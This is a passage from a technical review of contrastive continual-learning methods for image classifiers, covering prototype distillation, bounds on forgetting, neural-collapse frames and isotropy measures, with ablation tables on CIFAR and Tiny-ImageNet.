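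The probabilities describe the network at the end of a task and become outdated as the network changes. Li and colleagues argue that PRD limits this by keeping the similarities stable. They still train the final classifier as Co2L does, so the classifier learns the old classes from images chosen to be atypical.

### What each part of CCLIS contributes

The ablation on split CIFAR-10 used several buffer sizes.

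| Final accuracy (%) | 50 stored | 100 stored | 200 stored | 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype loss, random storage | 41.18 | 48.33 | 56.43 | 68.11 |
| With importance sampling | 35.43 | 49.18 | 58.37 | 68.88 |
| With PRD | 68.33 | 70.75 | 73.95 | 78.13 |
| With both | 67.09 | 72.57 | 74.95 | 78.57 |

PRD raises accuracy by 10 to 27 points, and importance sampling adds at most two. With only 50 stored images, importance sampling lowers accuracy, probably because five images per class are too few for a reliable estimate. With 200 stored images, choosing them by the sampling rule without correcting for their selection probabilities gave 54.18% accuracy, lower than storing images at random.

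With 200 stored images, CCLIS leads Co2L by 9.4 points (74.95% against 65.57%). About 2.9 points come from the prototype loss, 5.5 from PRD improving accuracy more than IRD does, and 1.0 from importance sampling. However, CCLIS also draws half of every batch from the buffer, while only about ten of the 512 images in a Co2L batch are stored ones. Some of the gain attributed to PRD may therefore come from this heavier replay.

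On CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images, IRD raised Co2L's accuracy only from 25.99% to 27.73%, while PRD and importance sampling together raised accuracy with the prototype loss from 27.89% to 42.39%. In task-incremental learning, CCLIS reached 72.93%, against 54.33% for Co2L and 63.09% for DER. CCLIS and Co2L fit their final classifiers to equally few old images, so Co2L's weaker CIFAR-100 results must be due at least partly to worse features.

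Prototypes are not always better distillation targets than other images. Dang and colleagues distilled similarities to fixed prototypes instead of learned ones and found little difference from IRD on CIFAR-10. Fixed prototypes reached 64.17% without a buffer and 69.20% with 200 stored images, compared with 63.65% and 70.54% for IRD. They also point out that CCLIS, unlike Co2L, cannot train its backbone without stored images.

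### CILA and its bound on forgetting

Wen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Contrastive Continual Learning*, kept IRD and studied how much weight it should have. They begin with a simplified contrastive loss that has one anchor x, one positive x⁺ from the same class and one negative x⁻ drawn from the classes of the same task:

v = f(x) · f(x⁺) − f(x) · f(x⁻),  contrastive loss = log(1 + exp(−v))

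Here f(x) is the embedding, which has length one, so v lies between −2 and 2 and the loss between 0.13 and 2.13. The distillation loss is IRD without a temperature, applied to these two similarities.

Let q be the probability that the old network gave the positive. Rearranging the cross-entropy gives

distillation loss = new contrastive loss + (1 − q) · v_new

Since v_new is at least −2, the new contrastive loss can exceed the distillation loss by at most 2(1 − q), which is small if the old network separated the pair well. Replacing 2(1 − q) with a straight-line bound in the old loss gives the paper's central lemma:

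new loss ≤ α · old loss + distillation loss + β

with α = 2e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 1.76 and β ≈ 0.015. A network that did well on some data, and whose similarities on that data have changed little, must still do fairly well on it.

Applying the lemma to one task after another gives the theorem. After T tasks, the sum of the final network's contrastive losses on all of them satisfies

total test loss ≤ α^(T−1) · loss_1 + Σ_{t=2}^{T} (α^(T−t) / γ_t) · loss_t + η

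γ_t = the smallest of 1/t and λ · k_tj for all j < t

where loss_t is the training loss on task t (contrastive loss plus λ times distillation loss), k_tj is the share of task j in the data used for distillation, and η does not depend on the trained network. A lower bound has the same form. The theorem assumes that the distillation loss is an average over all the data from earlier tasks, and that every loss is an average over the full distribution, not over a finite training set.

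### From the bound to an adaptive weight

Raising λ increases γ_t and so shrinks the coefficient of loss_t, until γ_t reaches 1/t. The smallest λ that gets it there is

λ = 1 / (t · smallest share k_tj)

At the fifth task, four earlier tasks with equal shares of 1/4 give λ = 0.8. If one task's share is 0.02, λ is 10. Co2L's fixed λ = 1 is therefore reasonable when the old tasks are about equally represented. This argument holds the training losses fixed while λ changes, but λ multiplies part of them and affects what the network learns.

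Because the shares are hard to estimate during training, CILA uses a simpler rule from the third task on:

λ_t = max(1, κ · sum of past distillation losses / sum of past contrastive losses)

with κ a constant. If κ = 1 and the past losses add up to 12 for distillation and 10 for the contrastive term, λ_t is 1.2. If they add up to 8 and 10, λ_t stays at 1. Wen and colleagues chose the ratio because it is easy to compute and stayed close to one in their experiments, so the theorem motivates the rule but doesn't imply it.

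CILA's gains over Co2L are small. With 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, it reached 67.06 ± 1.59%, compared with 65.57 ± 1.37%. Using the ratio without the minimum of 1 gave 66.52%, and capping it at 1 gave 66.36%. The capped version can only weaken distillation, yet it also beat Co2L, so the experiment does not show that stronger distillation caused the gains.

### What the bound leaves open

The theorem covers less than class-incremental learning requires. Each negative in its test loss comes from the anchor's own task, so the loss compares cats with dogs and cows with horses, but never cats with cows. A network could have a low total test loss and still confuse classes from different tasks. The theorem also bounds the contrastive loss rather than the accuracy of a classifier fitted to a small buffer. Co2L computes its distillation loss mostly on new images rather than on all the old data.

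The single-negative bound also becomes too loose to be useful. No network can have a contrastive loss below 0.127 or a distillation loss below 0.365 in this set-up. Even at these minimum values, the bound on the total loss over six tasks is about 20.7, while no network's total can exceed 12.8. So from six tasks onward, every network satisfies the bound, including one that has forgotten everything.

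Wen and colleagues also conclude that good training on early tasks matters most, which would explain the benefits of pre-training, because α is greater than one and multiplies the early losses repeatedly. In their own extension to n negatives, however,

α = 2e² / (n + e²)

which is less than one for eight or more negatives. Co2L uses hundreds, and with that many the bound gives early tasks the least weight. Pre-training may well help, but this theorem does not explain why.

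### Distilling only some dimensions

Meshkinnejad, Lizotte and colleagues (2023), in *Look-Ahead Selective Plasticity for Continual Learning of Visual Tasks*, took the opposite approach to CILA and relaxed IRD. Contrastive embeddings tend to use fewer dimensions than are available, so several dimensions carry overlapping information. Preserving all of them restricts the network without protecting much more knowledge.

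Their method, selective distillation, picks the dimensions to preserve when a new task arrives:

1. Pass the first batch of new images through the network before training on them.
2. Give each embedding dimension a mask value between 0 and 1. Train these values so that a nearest-class-mean classifier works well on the masked embeddings, with a penalty meant to keep few dimensions.
3. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the best mask.
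4. Apply IRD only to the dimensions with mask values above 0.5, after rescaling the shortened embeddings to length one.

Suppose two images have the embeddings (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the mask keeps the first two dimensions. The similarity of the full embeddings is 0.64. If training flips the sign of the second image's last value, that similarity falls to −0.64, and IRD penalizes the change. Selective distillation does not, because the masked embeddings, rescaled to unit length, are still (1, 0) and (0, 1).

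The new images serve as a stand-in for future tasks. To check that dimensions differ in how well they transfer, Meshkinnejad and colleagues drew 100 random sets of ten dimensions at each task boundary and fitted linear classifiers to them. Accuracy usually varied more between sets on future tasks than on past ones. After the fourth CIFAR-10 task, the standard deviation was 4.99 points on the remaining task and 2.92 on the earlier ones, but after the second task it was larger on the earlier tasks.

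With 200 stored images, selective distillation raised Co2L's accuracy from 65.57% to 73.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.88% to 16.02% on Tiny-ImageNet. Looking ahead at new data accounts for little of this gain. With 500 stored images on CIFAR-10, a mask fitted to the new batch gave 76.49% and one fitted to stored images gave 75.33%, against 74.26% for Co2L. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two masks differed by less than 0.1 points.

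The results depend on the size of the embedding, as expected from the argument about redundancy. On CIFAR-10, selective distillation beat Co2L from 32 dimensions upward. On Tiny-ImageNet it beat Co2L only with 512 dimensions, so Meshkinnejad and colleagues enlarged the embedding for that dataset. Their ablations do not include a random mask of the same size, which would show whether it matters which dimensions are preserved or whether preserving fewer is enough.

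Another variant kept the full IRD and shrank the gradients of the weights that contributed most to the chosen dimensions. It reached 71.30% on CIFAR-10 with 200 images but fell below Co2L on Tiny-ImageNet. Combining it with selective distillation gave worse results than selective distillation alone on both datasets.

### Later tests and extensions

Selective distillation gained far more by loosening IRD than CILA did by strengthening it, at least with small buffers. *Contrastive Continual Learning for Model Adaptability in Internet of Things*, a 2026 paper on networks of connected devices, gives a related warning that overly strong distillation can prevent the model from adapting when the data change abruptly.

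In *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting*, Tang, Wang and Chen (2025) compared Co2L, CILA and CCLIS on the same benchmarks. They reimplemented CILA because its code is not public, and took the Co2L and CCLIS results from Li and colleagues. The table combines these figures with those from the original papers.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | CIFAR-100, 200 stored | CIFAR-100, 500 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 stored |
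|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co2L | 65.57 | 74.26 | 27.73 | 36.39 | 13.88 | 20.12 |
| CILA | 67.06 | 76.03 | 30.18 | 37.06 | 14.55 | 20.64 |
| Selective distillation | 73.72 | 76.49 | – | – | 16.02 | 21.49 |
| CCLIS | 74.95 | 78.57 | 42.39 | 46.08 | 16.13 | 22.88 |

CCLIS has the best result in every column, but its lead over selective distillation is small on CIFAR-10 with 200 images and negligible on Tiny-ImageNet with 200. On CIFAR-100 it is far ahead, and of the three methods with results there, only CCLIS beats DER (31.23% and 41.36%). CILA remains below DER on that dataset.

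Tang and colleagues also extended Co2L's distillation, keeping IRD and adding a penalty on the squared distance between old and new features. They computed the penalty only on stored images so that it would interfere less with the new task. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images from 65.57% to 67.86%. The penalty appears to be a useful addition because it resists the rotations that IRD allows, although Cha and colleagues had found squared distance a poor replacement for IRD. Accuracy rose to 70.59% when Tang and colleagues also reserved a separate region of the feature space for each task.

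## Neural collapse methods and distillation towards set class positions

IRD and PRD take their targets from the saved network, so any fault in how that network arranged the classes passes to the next network. Another group of methods fixes each class's position in the feature space in advance and trains the network towards those positions on every task. The positions follow the arrangement that networks reach by themselves when trained for long enough on all the classes at once.

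### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at what happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly. The features and the classifier then settle into a structure they called neural collapse. It has four properties:

1. The features of each class shrink to their mean, so all the cat photographs in the training set get nearly the same vector.
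2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The classifier's decision becomes the same as picking the nearest class mean, which is the rule iCaRL imposes.

The arrangement in the second property is a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). For K classes it consists of K vectors of length one with

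e_i · e_j = −1 / (K − 1) for every pair of different classes

K equally spaced unit vectors are as far apart as possible when the cosine between each pair is −1 / (K − 1). If every pair has cosine c, the sum of the vectors has a squared length of K + K(K − 1)c, which cannot be negative, so c cannot be any lower. With three classes the cosine is −1/2, and the vectors point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart. With ten it is −1/9, or 96 degrees, and with a hundred it is −1/99, or 90.6 degrees.

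To build the frame, take K perpendicular vectors of length one, subtract their mean from each, and rescale:

E = √(K / (K − 1)) · U (I − (1/K) 1 1ᵀ)

The columns of U are the perpendicular vectors, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. For K = 3, subtracting the mean from (1, 0, 0) gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and multiplying by √1.5 gives about (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). Its dot product with the second vector, (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41), is −0.5.

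K equally spaced class vectors need at least K − 1 dimensions. An embedding with 128 dimensions therefore has room for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but not for the 200 of Tiny-ImageNet.

It is not clear that neural collapse is desirable. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images was accompanied by worse test accuracy or worse transfer to other tasks. Transfer matters in class-incremental learning because a network that keeps only what separates cats from dogs has less to build on when it has to learn cows and horses.

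### Reserving a place for every class

Neural collapse over all the classes does not happen when they arrive in sequence. SupCon has the same ideal arrangement as ordinary training, but only for classes trained together. With two classes per task, that arrangement puts them at opposite points, so the first CIFAR-10 task places aeroplanes opposite cars and the second places birds opposite cats. Only a few stored images keep the two pairs from ending up in the same places.

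Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse Terminus*, describe a related problem in methods that keep a classifier. When new classes arrive, a margin loss such as LUCIR's pushes the old and new classes apart. If the old class vectors move while the backbone stays fixed, they no longer point at the features of their own classes. Yang and colleagues call this the misalignment dilemma and attribute most forgetting to it. That claim is probably too strong, since features also drift and fade, as the probing experiments showed.

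To avoid this, they build one ETF for all the classes that will ever arrive and assign each class a vertex before training starts, so no task has to move an old class vector to make room for new classes.

Their earlier paper, *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature-Classifier Alignment for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2023), did this for sequences in which each new class has only a handful of images. In that setting, the backbone normally stays frozen after the first task. If the backbone also trains while the frame is fixed, new images start far from their vertices, and the large loss pulls the backbone away from what it learned earlier. Yang and colleagues therefore start each class's target at the nearest class mean and move it gradually to its vertex.

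Most methods of this kind use the dot-regression loss, according to *SAMix* (2025). For features f of length one and the vertex e_y of the correct class, it is

½ (e_y · f − 1)²

An image with a cosine of 0.6 to its vertex has a loss of 0.08, and one at right angles to it has a loss of 0.5. This loss only pulls the image towards its own vertex, whereas cross-entropy would also push it away from every other class. The vertices are fixed, so training on new images cannot lower the scores of old classes by changing the classifier, though it can still change the backbone.

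### SSD and FNC2

*SSD* (Montmaur, Larue and Vu, 2024) combines fixed class positions with contrastive continual learning. Lanza and colleagues describe two components: Neural Continual Collapse, a loss that maps representations to fixed simplex prototypes, and Simplex Structure Distillation, which keeps the relations between features and prototypes stable from task to task so that the method depends less on a replay buffer.

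FNC² (focal neural collapse contrastive) also combines distillation with a loss that pulls features towards fixed prototypes, but it keeps Co2L's comparisons between images. Dang and colleagues, who proposed the method, object that using prototypes alone ignores how images relate to one another. A photograph that resembles two classes should lie between them, and a loss that only pulls it towards one prototype does not allow for that.

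Let z_i be the embedding of an anchor, p_y the fixed prototype of its class and P(i) its positives, as in SupCon. FNC² uses a common denominator D_i, the sum of exp(z_i · z_k / τ) over all other views in the batch and of exp(z_i · p_l / τ) over the prototypes of all earlier tasks. Then

c_ij = exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / D_i,  r_i = exp(z_i · p_y / τ) / D_i

loss = −Σ_i (1 / (|P(i)| + 1)) · [ Σ_{j in P(i)} (1 − c_ij)^γ log c_ij + (1 − r_i)^γ log r_i ]

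The loss pulls an image towards others of its class, as SupCon does, and towards the class's prototype, and pushes it away from the prototypes of old classes. An image of a ship therefore moves away from the cat prototype even when the buffer holds no cats. As in Co2L, stored images never serve as anchors.

The factors with the exponent γ are meant to focus the loss on hard cases, such as two images of cats whose embeddings are still far apart. They can have very little effect in the published settings. A batch of 512 images gives each anchor 1,023 other views, and τ is 0.5, so neither c_ij nor r_i can exceed about 0.05. With γ = 1, the value for CIFAR-10, the weights of easy and hard pairs differ by at most about 5%.

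### Moving the weight from IRD to prototypes

The distillation loss, called hardness-softness distillation (HSD), mixes IRD with a prototype term. This term works like CCLIS's PRD, which preserves each image's similarities to the class prototypes, except that the prototypes here are fixed. The mixture is

HSD = (1 − α) · IRD + α · prototype term,  α = max(0, (e − e_0) / E)

where e is the current epoch, e_0 the length of a warm-up and E the number of epochs in the task. Later CIFAR-10 tasks last 100 epochs with a warm-up of 30. IRD therefore has the full weight for the first 30 epochs, α reaches 0.2 at epoch 50, and at the end it is 0.7, so IRD never disappears.

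Dang and colleagues justify the schedule by how the new images move during training. At the start of a task, the current network is a copy of the saved one, so both give the same similarities. Training then gathers ships in one place and trucks in another. The saved network's similarities still reflect the earlier arrangement, so the IRD loss rises, and they conclude that it counts for less and less in the total. They argue that the prototype term would hinder learning early on but becomes more useful as images approach their prototypes.

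The argument is only partly convincing. A rising loss does not show that a term is losing influence, because its gradient usually rises too. IRD's targets for the new images do go out of date, but so do the prototype term's, which come from the same saved network. If that network placed a ship image nearest to the aeroplane prototype, the prototype term pulls the image there for the whole task, while the contrastive loss pulls it towards the ship prototype.

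A better reason for combining the terms may be that each penalises changes that the other does not. IRD does not penalise rotations, which did no harm in Co2L, but here the prototypes are fixed, so a rotation would move the old classes away from their assigned positions. The prototype term penalises such a rotation, while IRD preserves details of the arrangement that distances to a few prototypes do not capture.

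### What FNC² gains

The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in five tasks. The rows with SupCon use Co2L's asymmetric version whenever there is a buffer.

| Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | No buffer | 200 stored | 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, no distillation | 53.25 | 53.57 | 58.56 |
| FNC², no distillation | 53.59 | 53.62 | 58.71 |
| SupCon and IRD (Co2L) | 58.89 | 65.57 | 74.26 |
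| FNC² and IRD | 63.65 | 70.54 | 74.81 |
| FNC² and prototype term | 64.17 | 69.20 | – |
| FNC² and HSD | 69.26 | 72.63 | 75.51 |

Without distillation, FNC² forgets as much as a loss with no fixed prototypes, even though it reserves a position for every class. With IRD, the prototypes add about five points when the buffer is empty or small and almost nothing when it holds 500 images. The two distillation terms perform about equally well alone, and combining them adds five more points without a buffer. This supports mixing the terms but not the schedule for mixing them, because the ablations include neither a constant mixture nor the reverse schedule.

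Pushing new images away from old prototypes brought a smaller gain, between 0.9 and 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An old prototype can stand in for old images only if they still lie near it.

As in the Co2L ablation, "no buffer" applies only to the training of the backbone. Dang and colleagues follow the same two-stage evaluation and acknowledge that it relies on a buffer. They trained a new classifier instead of assigning each test image to the nearest fixed prototype, which would have required no stored images.

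The next table covers the other datasets and adds CCLIS, with the figures its own developers published.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co2L, no buffer | 58.89 | 26.89 | 13.43 |
| FNC², no buffer | 69.26 | 32.57 | 14.54 |
| Co2L, 200 stored | 65.57 | 27.38 | 13.88 |
| FNC², 200 stored | 72.63 | 34.04 | 15.52 |
| CCLIS, 200 stored | 74.95 | 42.39 | 16.13 |

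FNC² outperforms Co2L in every comparison. Dang and colleagues left CCLIS out of their comparison because it cannot run without a buffer, but with 200 stored images CCLIS outperforms FNC² on all three datasets, by eight points on CIFAR-100. The case for FNC² is therefore strongest when a system can store few or no images.

FNC² is also less accurate than Co2L on newly learned tasks, which offsets most of its reduction in forgetting. On Tiny-ImageNet with 200 stored images, average forgetting fell from 73.3 points for Co2L to 52.1 for FNC², but final accuracy rose by less than two points. These figures imply that Co2L reached about 80% on each task right after learning it, while FNC² reached only about 62%.

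### Objections to a fixed frame

Dang and colleagues acknowledge the most practical objection, that one must know the number of classes before training starts. For a system that learns new objects for years, that number isn't known in advance. One can guess high and leave vertices unused, but Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, found that this lowers accuracy, which they attribute to the smaller angle between vertices.

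The geometry doesn't support that. Classes are 96.4 degrees apart in a frame for 10 classes, 90.6 degrees apart in a frame for 100, and 90.1 degrees apart in a frame for 1,000. The angle never falls below 90 degrees, however large the frame. Only the first few classes lose much separation, as when two classes that could be 180 degrees apart are placed about 90 degrees apart in a large frame. If a frame for 1,000 classes performs much worse than one for 100, the half-degree difference is unlikely to be the reason.

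Another objection is that a fixed target can pull old classes towards new ones. The third CIFAR-10 task contains dogs, which resemble the cats of the second. Dang and colleagues argue that as training packs dog features tightly around the dog prototype, it can also draw cat features away from their own fixed prototype and towards the dogs, especially if few cat images are stored for replay. This would explain why reserving class positions does not reduce forgetting unless a method also uses distillation.

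An ETF places cats as far from dogs as from trucks. Hinton and colleagues valued the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes because they show which classes resemble each other. In a fully collapsed network, the outputs for old images no longer contain this information. It remains only in the outputs for images whose features have not collapsed, such as those of new classes.

### A frame that grows

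ProNC, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no total in advance. It begins with the first task and enlarges the frame as classes arrive:

1. Train the first task with ordinary cross-entropy and compute the mean feature vector of each class.
2. Find the ETF closest to those means, using a matrix decomposition that gives the answer directly. The frame then starts where the features already are, not in a random orientation.
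3. Before each new task, add one new perpendicular vector to U for every new class and recompute the frame with the larger K.
4. Train on new and stored images with the loss below.
5. Classify a test image by the vertex with the highest cosine to its features.

loss = cross-entropy + λ_1 · ½ (e_y · f − 1)² + λ_2 · ½ (f_old · f − 1)²

The last term is feature distillation, where f_old is the saved network's feature vector for the same image, scaled to length one. Like LUCIR's penalty, it is zero when the feature vector's direction has not changed.

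Distillation remains necessary because enlarging the frame moves the old vertices. The construction gives the cosine between a class's old and new vertex as

√[ (K_old − 1) / K_old · K_new / (K_new − 1) ]

Going from two to four classes, as at the second CIFAR-10 task, moves every old vertex by 35 degrees. Going from 10 to 20 moves it by about 13 degrees, and going from 90 to 100 by about 2. The alignment and distillation terms therefore conflict most at the start of a sequence of small tasks.

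| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | CIFAR-100, 200 stored | CIFAR-100, 500 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 64.88 | 72.70 | 28.13 | 38.20 | 11.34 | 19.38 |
| LODE | 68.01 | 75.91 | 26.65 | 40.01 | 15.13 | 20.50 |
| Yang and colleagues' fixed frame | 51.59 | 60.93 | 26.38 | 33.77 | 10.95 | 18.24 |
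| ProNC | 65.58 | 73.95 | 42.99 | 48.94 | 27.44 | 29.06 |

LODE is a replay method that splits the classification loss into parts. It outperforms ProNC on CIFAR-10 at both buffer sizes in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that ProNC beats every baseline in every setting.

The CIFAR-100 column is also hard to interpret. ProNC learned the dataset in ten tasks, but the figures for iCaRL and DER match, to two decimal places, those Dang and colleagues give for five tasks. With 500 stored images and ten tasks, Boschini measured 46.5% for iCaRL, where the ProNC comparison lists 33.25%, and 49.9% for X-DER, a point above ProNC. The Tiny-ImageNet comparison is easier to trust because its DER figures match those in earlier studies. ProNC leads the best baseline there, a replay method called CSReL, by 9.3 points with 200 stored images and 6.9 with 500.

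How ProNC compares with contrastive methods depends on training time. Wang and colleagues trained every method for 50 epochs per task on the CIFAR datasets, whereas Co2L and FNC² had originally used 500 epochs for the first task. With the shorter schedule, FNC²'s accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images fell from 72.63% to 51.09%. They also compared ProNC with the contrastive methods trained on their longer schedules, but only on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where ProNC stayed ahead. On CIFAR-10, the published FNC² results are higher than ProNC's at both buffer sizes.

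The ablations used CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images.

| Version of ProNC | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 48.94 |
| First frame in a random orientation, then enlarged | 44.99 |
| No cross-entropy | 44.97 |
| Ordinary linear classifier | 44.49 |
| One fixed frame for all classes | 33.51 |
| No alignment with the frame | 23.22 |
| No feature distillation | 19.96 |

Without distillation, ProNC does worse than plain replay, which scored 22.35%. Its growing frame therefore needs distillation, as FNC²'s fixed frame did. Removing the alignment hurts nearly as much, perhaps because that version, if it still classified by vertices, compared images with positions the features had never been trained to reach.

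Adding ProNC to other methods raised accuracy from 33.25% to 38.87% for iCaRL, from 37.68% to 40.80% for LUCIR and from 49.93% to 51.32% for X-DER. Methods that already kept classes apart well gained less. DER++ rose from 38.20% to 47.34%, slightly below the 48.94% that ProNC reaches with plain replay. Stored logits therefore seem to add nothing once the features have both a target and a distillation term.

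ProNC can also run with an empty buffer, and its classification rule needs no stored images. With an empty buffer, it reached 32.28% on CIFAR-100 and 24.43% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 30.48% and 14.04% for FNC².

### A frozen base with a growing classifier

*Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCL-PNC, which also recomputes the ETF as classes arrive but protects old features by freezing them. The first three blocks of the network train on a large first task and then stay fixed. Each later task adds a block that takes in the outputs of the frozen base and the previous added block. A small network called the adapt-layer, which keeps training throughout, learns to map the result onto the ETF's vertices using the dot-regression loss. Distillation links each added block to the one before it, with the same squared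 penalty on direction as ProNC.

When trained on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then on five tasks of ten classes each, SCL-PNC had an average incremental accuracy of 70.92%. Zhang and colleagues call this the best result, but their table also lists 71.29% for PRL and 75.87% for TagFex. When SCL-PNC started from ten classes instead of 50, its accuracy fell from 91.1% after the first task to 50.5% after the last, as one would expect of a method that depends on a good frozen base.

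The network also grows with every task. It had 8.54 million parameters after the five added tasks, compared with 0.46 million for iCaRL.

The ETF classifier helped only in combination with the adapt-layer. With the growing network and an ordinary last layer, the average was 66.40%. Replacing that layer with the ETF classifier lowered it to 61.81%, and adding the adapt-layer raised it to 70.92%. Features need a trainable map to reach positions that were chosen without regard to them. ProNC avoids this need by fitting its first frame to the features. Removing distillation lowered the average by only about one point, because most of the old network was frozen and there was less for distillation to protect.

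### Regions for tasks

Tang and colleagues reserve a region for each task and let the classes arrange themselves inside it. Only the centres of the regions form a fixed ETF, so one needs to know the number of tasks but not the number of classes. They add two terms to SupCon. One penalises the squared distance between the mean of the task's features and its assigned centre. The other keeps the task's classes from spreading too far:

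Σ max(0, k − z_i · z_j), over pairs of images from different classes of the task

With K classes in the task, they prove that SupCon under the constraint z_i · z_j ≥ k still arranges the classes as a regular simplex, but a smaller one, with radius √((1 − 1/K)(1 − k)). The regions do not overlap if k is at least

1 − K / (K − 1) · sin²(θ / 2)

where θ is the angle between two centres. CIFAR-100 in five tasks has centres 104.5 degrees apart and 20 classes per task, which gives k ≥ 0.34. Classes of the same task can then be at most 70 degrees apart, compared with 93 if they had the whole space. Tiny-ImageNet, with ten tasks, allows only about 65. Clear separation between tasks therefore leaves less room within each one.

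The results fit this trade-off. With 200 stored images, the additions raised Co2L from 65.57% to 70.59% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.73% to 32.48% on CIFAR-100, but only from 13.88% to 14.30% on Tiny-ImageNet. Tang and colleagues attribute the small gain on Tiny-ImageNet to crowding inside the regions. CCLIS, which was already much better than Co2L, gained one to two points on each dataset.

Those totals include the feature distillation described in the previous section. On CIFAR-10, the regions alone added 1.7 points to Co2L and the distillation alone added 2.3. Together they added five points, slightly more than the sum of the two. Every version included Co2L's IRD, so the test does not show how the regions would perform without any distillation.

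The loss acts on the backbone's features because Co2L discards the projection head before fitting the classifier, so a region reserved in the embedding space after the head would not carry over. Overestimating the number of tasks changed accuracy little on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which largely addresses the objection that this number must be known in advance. The centres of a larger frame are still at least 90 degrees apart, so an overestimate shrinks each task's region only modestly.

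## NCI and the 2026 experiment on feature-space isotropy

Methods with fixed or growing frames are based on the assumption that a network forgets less when its features keep the arrangement that joint training would give them. Lanza and colleagues started from the related view that joint training produces isotropic features, which vary by the same amount in every direction, and that training on one task at a time makes features less isotropic. They measured isotropy for four contrastive losses, two of them new, then added a term that rewards isotropy to see whether accuracy would rise.

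### The NCI loss

The more elaborate of the two new losses is NCI, short for "neural collapse inspired". It keeps both parts of Co2L, asymmetric SupCon and IRD, and adds two terms based on class prototypes:

NCI = asymmetric SupCon + λ_1 · IRD + SupProto + λ_2 · PIRD

with λ_1 = λ_2 = 1. The prototype c_k of class k is the mean of its cluster. FNC² and ProNC place their prototypes on the vertices of a simplex ETF, whereas NCI takes them from wherever the classes happen to lie. It therefore doesn't need to know the number of classes, but neither prototype term forces equal angles between them.

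SupProto pulls each embedding z_i towards the mean of its own class y and away from the other means:

SupProto = Σ_i −log [ exp(z_i · c_y / τ) / Σ_{k ≠ y} exp(z_i · c_k / τ) ]

Unlike an ordinary softmax, the published SupProto formula leaves the image's own class out of the denominator. Suppose a ship image has a similarity of 0.8 to the ship mean, 0.4 to the truck mean and 0 to the cat mean. At τ = 0.5 the published formula gives a loss of −0.43, while an ordinary softmax would give 0.50. Under the published formula, the gradient with respect to the ship similarity always has size 1/τ = 2, however close the image is to the ship mean. Under an ordinary softmax it would be 0.79 here and would shrink as the image approached the mean. The formula may be a misprint, but if the code follows it, SupProto never stops pulling images of the same class together.

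PIRD distils each image's similarities to the class means saved after the previous task:

p_ik = softmax of z_i · c_k over the saved means

PIRD = −Σ_i Σ_k p_ik(saved) · log p_ik(current)

PIRD compares both the saved and the current embeddings with the same old means. IRD does not penalise a rotation of the whole embedding space, but PIRD does, because the old means do not rotate with the embeddings. CCLIS's PRD has the same form, except that its prototypes continue to be trained. Lanza and colleagues do not say whether SupProto recomputes the means of old classes during later tasks. If it does, it can use only the stored images.

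They compared NCI with Co2L, with plain asymmetric SupCon and with their other new loss, SupCP, which is SupCon plus SupProto.

| Loss | Contrastive term | Pull towards class means (SupProto) | IRD | PIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | yes | no | no | no |
| SupCP | yes | yes | no | no |
| Co2L | yes | no | yes | no |
| NCI | yes | yes | yes | yes |

NCI differs from Co2L by two terms, so the comparison does not separate the effect of SupProto from that of PIRD.

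### Three measures of geometry

Let γ_1, …, γ_D be the variances of the features along their D principal directions. Perfectly isotropic features have equal variances. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) proposed a score for this in *IsoScore*. They rescale the list of variances to length √D and measure its distance from a list of ones:

v = √D · γ / ‖γ‖

δ = ‖v − 1‖ / √(2(D − √D))

IsoScore = [(D − δ²(D − √D))² − D] / [D(D − 1)]

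The formula is simpler than it looks. Both v and the list of ones have length √D, so ‖v − 1‖² = 2D − 2Σv_i. Then δ²(D − √D) = D − Σv_i, and the inner bracket reduces to Σv_i. Its square is D · (Σγ_i)² / Σγ_i². The last factor is a standard quantity called the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ γ_i)² / Σ γ_i²

and the score becomes

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (D − 1)

If k of the D directions have equal variance and the others have none, PR = k² / k = k, so IsoScore is (k − 1) / (D − 1). Rudman and colleagues prove the same formula. For example, in nine dimensions, five directions with equal variance give an IsoScore of 0.5.

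Lanza and colleagues add a second measure, IsoEntropy, which treats the variances as a probability distribution:

γ̂_j = γ_j / Σ_i γ_i,  IsoEntropy = −(Σ_j γ̂_j log γ̂_j) / log D

When variance is split equally among k directions, each γ̂_j is 1/k, the entropy is log k, and IsoEntropy is log k / log D. IsoEntropy was introduced because, in many dimensions, random sampling makes even a perfectly isotropic cloud look uneven, which lowers its IsoScore. For n samples of isotropic Gaussian data, PR is about D / (1 + D/n). In 512 dimensions, PR/D is therefore about 0.5 for 512 samples and about 0.95 for 10,000, the size of the CIFAR test sets. Sampling error is thus serious for a training batch but minor for a whole test set.

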